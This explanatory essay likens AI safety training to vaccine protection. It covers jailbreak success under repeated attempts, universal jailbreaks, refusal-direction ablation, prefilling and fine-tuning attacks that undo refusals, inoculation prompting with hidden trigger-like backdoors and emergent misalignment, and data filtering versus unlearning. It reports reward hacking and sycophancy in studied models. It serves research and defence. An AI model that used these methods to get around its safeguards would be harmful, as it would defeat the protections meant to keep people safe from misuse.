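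Their explanation is that the requests differ enormously in difficulty. Of 800 requests, for example, 400 might break after roughly ten attempts, 200 after a hundred, 100 after a thousand, 50 after ten thousand, and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts then halves the number of unbroken requests, even though each request's own chance of holding out falls exponentially. This halving corresponds to the exponent of 0.3 in the table of predictions. Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that the average curve has exponent b if the density of requests with a chance θ of breaking per attempt is proportional to θ^(b−1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it is.

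The success rate per attempt among unbroken requests falls over time because the easy ones have already been broken, even though the model is no better at refusing on the thousandth attempt than on the first. The same selection can make an all-or-nothing vaccine's efficacy appear to rise when researchers compare hazards.

One model in their data, Llama 3 8B, had a curve that rose faster than any power law would. It was jailbroken on every request within the attempts allowed, so it had no large group of very resistant requests to slow the average. Of the models examined, it came closest to uniform leaky protection.

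Schaeffer and colleagues found the same mixture of exponential and power-law curves in language models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems. No safety training suppressed those answers; some problems were much harder for the models than others. The shape of an ASR@N curve is therefore poor evidence that a refusing model still has the capability. A request might fail a thousand times because the training suppresses the answer unusually well, or because the model barely knows the answer. The evidence for a surviving capability is the content of the answers the model does give.

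### Requests that never break

A beta distribution gives every request some chance of breaking, however small, so it implies that ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some requests may be unbreakable under a given attack, perhaps because a filter always stops them, so they add a share of requests, π, whose chance of breaking is exactly zero. The curve then levels off at 1 − π, and π measures the all-or-nothing part of the protection. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one published defence and found that 78% of requests to one model and 85% to another had not broken after 100 attempts each, but 100 attempts are too few to show that any of these requests would never break.

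*Escaping Alignment* (2026) treats requests that the model refused in every test as censored observations, meaning that the study ended before the event happened, rather than assuming they are immune. Epidemiologists do the same with volunteers who are still healthy at the end of a trial, since they might have fallen ill later.

Data alone often cannot show whether protection is leaky or all-or-nothing. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of complying with a request at each attempt, there is a 37% probability that it will refuse all of 10,000 attempts, and the record would look the same as for a request it always refuses. The difference matters little against an attacker who can make only a few hundred attempts. It matters more against one who can automate millions, because the model would then almost certainly comply at least once unless its protection against that request were complete.

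### Errors by the judge

All these measurements depend on how harmful answers are identified, and in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment the choice of method greatly changed the result. The simplest method, keyword matching, counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By this standard, all 50 unaltered requests succeeded at least once within 100 attempts. The share fell to 80% with a classifier trained on human preferences, 50% with the judge that looked for specific and convincing answers, and about 42% when the researchers read answers themselves. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

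Repeated sampling magnifies a judge's mistakes as well as a model's. Nguyen and colleagues consider a hypothetical judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. Even if the model never produced anything harmful, this judge would count about 39.5% of requests as broken after fifty answers to each, and 63% after a hundred. A model with perfect protection would then look leaky, because the share of requests counted as broken would follow the smooth exponential curve expected from leaky protection. Vaccine researchers face the same problem when they repeatedly screen volunteers with a test that occasionally gives false positives.

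A false-positive rate of only about 0.7% would produce the whole 50% result from Llama 2. That seems unlikely to have happened, because the researchers, in their own reading, largely agreed with the stricter judge about which requests had broken. But they describe that reading as informal and subjective, and nobody had independently validated the judge for this task. Judges also disagreed in Feng and colleagues' experiments, where ASR@1000 for attack B on Llama-3.1-8B was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other.

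Nguyen and colleagues suggest that conventional safety training may provide "probabilistic suppression rather than robust behavioral exclusion", which in vaccine terms would make it leaky. They call this a hypothesis. More sampling might reveal a suppressed tendency to answer, but it might also produce more nonsense that a judge mistakes for an answer. They add that their results concern behaviour and do not show what knowledge remains in the model's weights. They tested one small model on 50 requests and did not repeat the whole experiment. They also reported only the result after 100 attempts, so it is unknown how the success rate changed with the number of attempts up to that point. They recommend that researchers publish success rates for a range of attempt budgets, which would show this.

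### Filters, bans and rate limits

Companies seldom rely on the model's refusals alone. Anthropic runs Claude Fable 5 with safety classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar combination of model refusals, traffic monitors, and later investigation of suspicious accounts.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer at each attempt, and a filter lets through one attempt in ten. If the two fail independently, the risk per attempt drops to 0.1%, and the risk of at least one harmful answer over 90 attempts falls from 60% to 8.6%. The protection is still leaky, because after 900 attempts the risk is back to 59%. With the filter, it takes about ten times as many attempts to reach the same risk, just as a leaky vaccine with 90% efficacy delays infection about tenfold.

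The two layers might also fail on the same wordings. If every wording that gets past the model also gets past the filter, the risk over 90 attempts stays at 60%. For biological misuse, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to make their errors less likely to coincide.

A filter can change the kind of protection by adding an all-or-nothing layer around a leaky model. This would happen if the filter always gave the same verdict on a particular request, blocking 90% of requests and passing the other 10%. The average risk over 90 attempts would then be about 6%, and it could never rise above 10%, because repeating a blocked request would never get it through. In practice, an attacker can reword a request, and each new wording may get a new verdict.

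Bans and rate limits instead reduce the number of exposures and leave the risk at each one unchanged. In the example above, the filter flags nine attempts in ten. If the company closes an account after its third flagged attempt, the user gets three or four attempts on average, and the chance of a harmful answer before the ban is about 0.3%, compared with 8.6% for someone who makes all 90 attempts. The epidemiological equivalent is isolation, which protects people however well the vaccine works. This protection depends on the attacker not returning with new accounts or learning from other people's attempts.

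ASR@N counts a request as broken after a single success, which may overstate the danger when an attacker needs sustained help. OpenAI makes this argument about biological weapons. It is less worried about one answer getting past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across many steps, and it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make that difficult. The argument is reasonable if successes are rare and independent, but much weaker if the attacker finds a method that works every time. OpenAI therefore prioritises defending against widely reusable jailbreaks.

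### Deployed models in 2026

The experiments above used small or fairly old models, mostly without the outer defences that companies now add. Evidence about current systems comes mainly from professional testers, who usually measure how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safety rules for a whole class of requests.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compares two models released six months apart and finds that the newer one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain malicious requests. The UK government described the same result as an increase from minutes to several hours. It also said that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

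Protection also varies between kinds of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a tester describes one model that took about five hours to break on a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. The tester attributes the difference to companies investing heavily in a few areas. This is similar to a vaccine programme that gives most recipients one dose and a chosen minority thirty. A single average for the whole model would not describe either kind of request well.

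A universal jailbreak does not fit a model of many independent exposures. In spring 2026, UK AISI's experts found one for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it drew prohibited content on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, though all of those requests might have seemed well protected before the discovery. Finding such a jailbreak may take many failed attempts, but once someone has it, the success rates measured earlier no longer apply.

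Later models have resisted attacks better in some tests, but results vary widely between companies. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to measure the cost of making each one reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It cost less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* reports that more than 1,000 hours of external testing found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that UK AISI made progress towards one in its initial testing period.

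In its system card for the successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic stated that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. It also said that it had chosen a wide safety margin because the model was more capable at cyber tasks, so its classifiers still block some harmless or borderline requests. Results like these are encouraging, but a system that has held for a thousand hours may be immune or may leak very slowly. The test cannot distinguish between the two, and neither can 10,000 failed attempts on a single request.

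OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, come closest to the measurements a vaccine researcher would want. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For conversations in which an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers, OpenAI instead reports results as a function of the attacker's budget. The model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all N attempts, so the pass rate is one minus ASR@N. OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests without the model's outer safeguards, so they measure only one layer of the defence.

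The system card also covers prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file try to redirect an AI agent. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks on average, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If every scenario carried the same 0.21% risk per attempt, Astra would fail at least once in half of them within about 330 attempts. The average would be the same if all the failures came from a handful of weak scenarios, but Astra would then resist any number of attempts in the others.

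An outside company, Gray Swan, tested repeated attempts on a set of 1,810 attacks. It estimated the success rate within 15 attempts per scenario at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was clearly more robust, but 15 attempts is a short trial. At 150 attempts, Astra's figure would still be 8.5% if the remaining scenarios were immune, and about 59% if every scenario had the same leaky protection. The earlier experiments on smaller models suggest that the true figure lies between these two, but finding it would require a longer series of attempts.

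## What safety training changes inside a model, and how it is undone

Counts of successful jailbreaks measure how often safety training fails, but they can't show whether the training stops the harmful computation or only keeps its result out of the output. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to find out by reading and altering the internals of models, mostly small ones with public weights because the work requires that access.

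Each layer of a language model takes in a long list of numbers, does arithmetic on it using the weights, and passes the result on. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. The weights stay the same from one request to the next, but the model computes new activations each time. A capability that survives safety training is therefore stored in the weights, while a harmful computation under way, the counterpart of infection, would have to appear in the activations.

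### Wrappers and bypasses

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, began with models that did little more than count. They considered a model to have a capability if a simple readout from any of its layers gave the right answer, whatever the final output was. One model learned in pretraining to count letters in a string, mainly a's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one.

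After this training the model seemed to have lost the ability to count a's. In runs with a low learning rate (small adjustments to the weights at each step), deleting 5 to 15 neurons, the individual units within a layer, restored it. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from the model's activations. The probe could usually recover the number of a's even though the model now output the number of b's. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for the small addition that fine-tuning made. It is the clearest case of a disease-blocking change, because the old computation still runs and only the result is different.

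A probe may find information that the network never uses, and Barez and colleagues warn against concluding too much from the mere presence of information. The deletions are better evidence here because they restored the behaviour.

Counting letters is very different from refusing to help with a crime, so the team also tested models that write simple English stories. The models had learned to include features such as plot twists, and the researchers fine-tuned them to leave the twists out. One version of the fine-tuning reduced twists to 12% of stories, the same share as in a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the first model put them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The first model's early lead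 suggests that fine-tuning had left much of the ability in place.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a different arrangement in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They first located the components in its weights that push it towards writing insults and obscenities. They then trained it on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one text over another without a separate reward model. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

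Training left the toxic components almost unchanged. It made tiny changes throughout the model that together shifted the activations just enough to avoid triggering those components. When the researchers made seven of them easier to trigger, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458.

This bypass is closer to blocking infection than the wrapper is, because the harmful components are much less active, but the model remains as susceptible as before. Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the two studies differ because preference training penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour. This penalty would spread small changes across the model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and could make a larger change in one place.

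### The first few words of an answer

Both of those studies are now dated, and neither involved a model that refuses requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied two models that do, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) They argued that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins.

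The probability that a model gives a harmful answer h to a request x is the product of two factors:

P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h)

If training brings the first factor close to zero, the product is close to zero however large the second factor is. Little in training pushes the second factor down. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, rather than beginning to comply and then changing their minds. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalised for how it would continue from one.

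Several measurements support this account. On 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama-2 opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96% of the time. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but only 2% when the researchers started its answer with a refusal. The two versions' predictions differed far more for the first few tokens of a harmful answer than for later ones. The safety-trained version went on to produce harmful content in 42% of cases when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57% when they supplied the first forty.

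These results also suggest one reason refusals can be leaky. If a refusal depends on a few opening tokens, and the model picks each token partly at random, some responses will open differently and continue into an answer. Qi and colleagues explain in the same way why varying the randomness settings can defeat a model's refusals.

To make the protection deeper, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off partway and turns into a refusal. They also included ordinary requests so that the model would stay useful. Supplying the opening of a harmful answer now worked in 3% to 5% of cases. An attack that searches for effective strings of text succeeded on 18% of the requests, down from 37%. The model's score on a general helpfulness test fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, told O'Regan (2025), in *Why it's so easy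 to jailbreak AI chatbots*, that deeper training is necessary for a robust defence but not enough by itself.

Two years later, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow protection as normal. It accepts that the protection sits near the start of the output and tries to make it harder to skip. The model first writes an assessment of the request and then a decision, which controls the response. The effect of training is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades. The start of the output is better protected, but the model's predictions for later text are largely unchanged.

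### Directions that control refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. The difference between two such averages is a direction in the space of possible activations, much as north-east is a direction on a map. In each model, they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models answered harmful requests they would normally refuse. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including one model that declined to list the benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous.

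Later work found that refusal has more than one mechanism, though the safety part still has a simple control. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and related behaviour, including refusals on safety grounds and replies to questions too vague to answer. The categories had clearly different directions, some almost at right angles. Yet strengthening any of them made the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals but left between 30% and 50% of the refusals in the other categories.

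Recognising harm also seems to be partly separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and co-workers found separate directions for the two in 2025. Under some jailbreaks, the internal signal that a request was harmful remained while the refusal disappeared. But in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found that effective jailbreaks also weakened the signal of harmfulness in most of the models they studied.

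For chat models, then, the evidence suggests that safety training blocks a harmful answer near its start. In vaccine terms, this is closer to preventing infection than to hiding symptoms, but it offers little help once an infection has begun. The experiments show that a harmful answer becomes available when the refusal fails, but not whether the model was already working it out behind the refusal. The wrapper in the counting model did hide a computation that was still running, but whether refusals in large chat models ever do the same remains unsettled.

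### Why a little more training brings the answers back

Fine-tuning changes a model most where its predictions are most wrong. If someone trains a safety-trained model on harmful answers, its largest errors are in the first few tokens, where it predicts a refusal. Those predictions change first, and most of the protection depends on them. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 22% after two steps, 76% after four and 88% after six. A few steps could hardly have taught the model so much about so many kinds of harm, so most of the capability must already have been there.

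Training on harmless material can have a milder version of the same effect. Learning to summarise conversations trains a model to start the task immediately, which may weaken its habit of opening with a refusal. Jain and colleagues offer a related explanation, in which a model learning a new task starts to reuse an old ability and loses the wrapper around it. The table shows the share of harmful requests answered after further training on different material. Before that training, the shares were 1.5% for Llama-2 and 1.8% for Gemma. For the "protected" columns, Qi and colleagues limited how much the training could change the model's predictions for the first five tokens.

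| Further training on | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, protected | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The harmful examples undid the refusals of both models. Harmless training noticeably damaged only Llama-2's refusals, and only on two of the three tasks, so the common claim that any fine-tuning destroys safety is too strong. Protecting the first five tokens prevented most of the damage while still letting the models learn their new tasks, which is further evidence that the protection was concentrated there. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could impose this restriction, but anyone who has the weights could train without it.

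This loss of protection only loosely resembles the third way a vaccine can fail, in duration, because immunity can wane without anyone doing anything, while a model's weights do not change between uses. A copy that nobody retrains will refuse as reliably in a year as it does today, at least against the same attacks. A closer medical parallel is a stem-cell transplant, which can wipe out the immunity a patient gained from childhood vaccines, so that doctors have to repeat the vaccinations. In both cases, an intervention has changed the system that held the protection. The loss can also be broad, as it is with a transplant, affecting many kinds of request at once, but only in the retrained copy.

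### When a broken model looks unsafe

This damage is hard to measure because fine-tuning can also affect whether a model gives sensible answers at all. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on each of five harmless datasets with four combinations of settings, for a total of 80 training runs. After every pass through the data, they recorded the model's accuracy on the new task, the coherence of its text and its answers to 1,840 unsafe requests.

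Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes and then fell. By the fifth pass, the two largest models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and one of the smaller ones was safer. Only the smallest, with a billion weights, became more harmful on average. A researcher who stopped after one pass would have reported a loss of safety that more training might have reversed. The final versions were also usually the most accurate, so practitioners would be most likely to use them.

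Some of the replies classed as harmful were meaningless. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions began to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous help. A reply of "B" gives no such help, but Llama Guard, an automated judge from Meta, classed many of these replies as unsafe. It therefore counted a loss of capability as a loss of safety. Even on a dataset of ordinary instructions, where incoherent replies were unlikely, its verdicts did not match those of a second judge that assessed only whether the model had complied.

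Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend choosing training settings by how well the model learns its new task, and measuring safety only afterwards. Their results weaken the evidence about harmless fine-tuning more than the evidence about deliberate attacks. Incoherence can't easily explain a rise from 1.5% to 88% within six steps, because the same model could give fluent harmful answers as soon as someone supplied the opening.

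### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is meant for training data that teaches a bad habit along with a useful skill, such as programming solutions rigged to pass their tests. Developers change only the requests in the data, so that they openly ask for the flaw, and leave the flawed answers as they are. This is intended to make the model less likely to show the flaw after training.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested the method in four settings. Each combined a skill the researchers wanted with an unwanted habit.

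| Model | Unwanted habit in the data | Added instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | Code that passes only the visible test | Pass only the given test | More correct code and less cheating; two of four instructions left the model better than before training |
| Llama 3 8B | Higher scores for restaurant reviews that mention ambience | Score those reviews higher | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
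| Gemma 2B | Agreeing with the user's answer to a maths problem | Treat the user's answer as correct | Most instructions of this kind reduced agreement with wrong answers, usually at a small cost in accuracy |
| Qwen-2-7B | Abuse in persuasive online replies | Write a mean reply | Four of five instructions reduced abuse; those that worked also made replies slightly more persuasive |

The first result is the most striking, because every solution in the training data involved cheating. Wichers and colleagues also compared inoculation with training the model as usual and then telling it to behave well. Inoculation usually worked better, but it was sensitive to wording. In the maths setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

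Wichers and colleagues think the method works because it removes the pressure to learn the habit. If a model already cheats when told to, training it on cheating under that instruction changes little. Consistent with this, instructions that drew out more of the habit before training tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 across four comparisons. The method has other limits. Developers have to know in advance which habit they want to prevent, longer training sometimes reduces the benefit, and some inoculated models became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

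The name "inoculation prompt" fits only loosely. A vaccine prepares the body to fight a later infection, whereas an inoculation prompt is supposed to account for the behaviour in the training data so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit.

### Learned, but tied to a prompt

One objection is that the model still learns the habit but ties it to the instruction. It would then misbehave only when given the instruction or something similar enough. Inoculation would then be like a vaccine that controls when symptoms appear but doesn't prevent infection.

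In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found behaviour of this kind when they studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, begins to misbehave in unrelated ways, for instance by praising Nazis. Inoculation stopped this on ordinary questions in all three datasets they tried. The misbehaviour returned when they used the inoculation prompt or harmless prompts of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. It was less common, but still present, when the model had generated the training answers itself or when those answers included written reasoning. Both conditions probably apply when Anthropic uses the method in its own reinforcement learning.

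In August 2026, a researcher studied the question by examining the internals of Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. The researcher trained four copies on the same dataset of bad medical advice, with different system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The first had no added prompt, the second had a standard inoculation prompt describing a malicious assistant, the third had neutral facts (one said that Iceland has no mosquitoes), and the fourth had 2,500 rewordings of the malicious prompt. The controls were a fifth copy trained on correct advice and the original model, without this training.

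On 41 questions unrelated to medicine, asked without the training prompts, the copy trained with no added prompt gave misaligned answers 37.4% of the time. The inoculated copy did so 3.6% of the time, about the same as the untrained model. The rate was 14.3% for the copy trained with neutral facts and 16.7% for the one trained with reworded prompts. By this measure, inoculation worked very well, but only with one fixed wording.

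The researcher then restored each copy's training prompt. A judge rated, from 0 to 1, how closely the inoculated copy's answers to held-out medical questions matched the bad advice. The rating rose from 0.05 to 0.79, slightly above the 0.77 for the copy that had no inoculation. The researcher also measured activations inside the model along a direction associated with misalignment. With their prompts restored, all three copies trained with prompts moved about halfway from the level of the correct-advice copy to that of the openly misaligned one. This is good evidence that inoculation only switches off some of what it seems to remove.

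Training on correct medical advice also moved a well-behaved copy 61% of the way along the same direction, so much of what the internal measure captures is medical training. The recovered bad advice is ambiguous too, since a model told to be malicious may give bad advice even if it was never trained to.

On a set of eight general questions, the malicious prompt raised the rate of misaligned answers in the inoculated copy from zero to 36.8%, but the untrained model gave misaligned answers 39.7% of the time with the same prompt. Inoculation had therefore not made the model more susceptible to that prompt. Without the untrained model for comparison, the increase would have looked like evidence of a hidden fault. A prompt with the opposite meaning had no effect on the inoculated copy, unlike in some of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

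Restoring the neutral facts had a worse effect, raising misaligned answers from 0.4% to 22.6%, compared with 0.2% in the untrained model. Four new factual sentences of the same length, about subjects such as Venus and pianos, had about the same effect. Production system prompts are full of plain factual statements, so they could easily trigger misaligned answers by accident.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses the same kind of control to measure a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour. It takes the rise in bad behaviour under a suspect prompt and subtracts the rise that the same prompt causes in the untrained model. By this measure, the malicious prompt left essentially no backdoor in the August test, and the neutral facts left one of about 22 percentage points.

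In their original experiments, Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing in the programming language C#, worked much worse than instructions describing the unwanted habit. This is the closest thing to a reply from the method's proponents, and it means that a mere difference between the training prompt and the normal one could not explain the whole effect. The August test partly agrees, since neutral facts suppressed misbehaviour less than the malicious prompt did. But rewordings that kept the malicious prompt's meaning did no better than the neutral facts, which is hard to explain by meaning alone. Most likely, both processes occur, and the inoculation prompt reduces what the model needs to learn while also becoming a cue for what it does learn. The balance could differ elsewhere, because the August test covered one model and one dataset, and the researcher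 added the comparisons with restored activations and new factual sentences after seeing earlier results.

Newer versions of the method try to limit what remains. *Inoculation Adapters* reports fewer surprising backdoors, although directly asking for the unwanted trait can still bring it out. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) presents a variant intended to narrow the triggers while keeping the traits developers want. It also explores locking the remaining behaviour behind a password, which would be unnecessary if training had removed that behaviour.

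### When suppression may be enough

Safety training can succeed even if the harmful ability survives. To judge a model's propensities, we need to know how it behaves in the conditions it will meet. If it rarely misbehaves in any of them, it matters little that a researcher could bring the misbehaviour back by editing its activations. Dubiński and colleagues found triggers that still elicited misbehaviour, but they report that the methods they tested often removed it in ordinary conditions and reduced it even when the triggers were present. They think the methods may still be worth using if developers understand their limits.

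It is hard to know which conditions to test. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code. That is an ordinary request from a programmer, and a developer who had tested only plain conversation would have missed the misaligned answers it produced. Suppression can be an adequate answer to a bad propensity, but the case for it depends on how wide a range of conditions has been tested.

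Suppression protects much less well against misuse. An attacker chooses the conditions and will look for strange ones that produce harmful answers, even if such answers are rare in realistic conditions. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. The model's only internal protection against that person is to lack the dangerous capability, which is the aim of unlearning and filtering the pretraining data.

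## Keeping dangerous knowledge out, or taking it out

If a model lacks the knowledge that a harmful answer requires, an attacker gains little by getting past its refusals. No prompt could start the harmful computation, so the protection would be equivalent to sterilising immunity. Filtering the pretraining data has so far come closer to this than unlearning has, but the best evidence for filtering comes from fairly small models and one area of biology.

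### Filtering the training data

A pretraining dataset contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a first filter that needed little computation to select documents for closer checking. The researchers had a large language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons, then searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of documents passed this filter and stayed in. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, could then use the full text of each flagged document to distinguish dangerous biology from text that only shared its vocabulary, as a hospital leaflet on infections might. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

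The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered data. For another, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the search flagged, 8.4% of the main dataset. For a third, they used the same strict filtering for most of the training and both filters in the final phase. Because the models were otherwise alike, any difference in what they knew came from the filtering.

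O'Brien and colleagues measured that knowledge with a public multiple-choice exam on facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense did not fall.

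A model that still has the knowledge could also fail an exam, so the researchers ran a more informative test and tried to teach the models what they had missed. They trained them on the 24,453 documents twice through, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained resistant to relearning throughout, more than ten times as long as models with the best protection added after pretraining. By comparison, six steps on harmful examples had undone most of Llama-2's refusals.

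The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more. They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding suitable text. Making the exam and its accompanying datasets cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering would be a serious obstacle to a novice with a rented computer, but a much smaller one to a state laboratory with its own biologists.

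The researchers also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information. They had a language model rewrite the biology documents with errors and added these versions to the last phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' exam scores. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

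### What a filtered model can still do

Filtering the training data keeps a model from memorizing the removed material, but the model can still understand that material when it appears in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract.

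Some people have a similar gap in their resistance to HIV. They inherit two defective copies of the CCR5 gene, so their cells lack a receptor that most strains of the virus use to enter. They are almost completely protected against those strains, but strains that use a different receptor can still infect them.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passage to give the model could simply read it, so the model adds little. The gap matters more with an AI agent that can search thousands of papers and combine what it finds, because few people could do that unaided.

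Filtering also seems to work poorly on propensities. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data, then gave the models safety training. The resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. Both teams suggested that a model may need some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a related concern, that a model trained on few examples of something develops a poor internal representation of it, which makes later training less effective.

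O'Brien and colleagues think this explanation applies to propensities but not to precise knowledge. A technical fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, and a model never trained on them will not learn it. By contrast, a model needs only ordinary English to produce an insult. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far and suggests that filtering is better suited to preventing misuse than misalignment.

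### Taking knowledge out afterwards

Unlearning starts with a trained model, a "forget set" of text examples showing what it should lose, and a "retain set" showing what it should keep. In the simplest version, further training raises the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. The forget set is usually small, so the training has to generalise from a few examples to a whole body of knowledge.

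O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a more elaborate method. Circuit breaking keeps the model's activations unchanged for text in the retain set and pushes those for text in the forget set at right angles to their original direction, which is meant to scramble the model's processing of the subject. They also tried a variant that disturbs the activations during training to draw out hidden knowledge, so that training can act on it too. The table summarises how filtering and circuit breaking performed.

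| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam | Better than no protection | Better than filtering |
| Further training on biothreat text | Resisted for 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| Further training on Wikipedia text | No knowledge returned | Knowledge returned quickly |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Model used it | Model usually failed to use it |
| Further training and answer supplied | Failed | Failed |

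In the third row, the knowledge came back after retraining on Wikipedia text chosen without regard to biology. Such text would teach a model little about biological weapons, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights, and circuit breaking had blocked access to it. Yet circuit breaking did better when the answer was in the prompt, because it interferes with the processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Combining the two methods made up for some of each one's weaknesses, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

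Tests of this kind need to distinguish recovering knowledge from learning it afresh. If a model passes a biology exam after further training on biology, the training may have taught it the answers. Deeb and Roger addressed this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that could not be worked out from them.

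Suppose a model could once give the birthdays of a hundred people, and unlearning has apparently erased them all. A tester trains it on fifty of the birthdays and asks about the other fifty. The first fifty give no information about the rest, so if the model now gets most of the rest right, it must have retained them. Deeb and Roger found that, for knowledge acquired in pretraining, this procedure recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning, so the methods of the time had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

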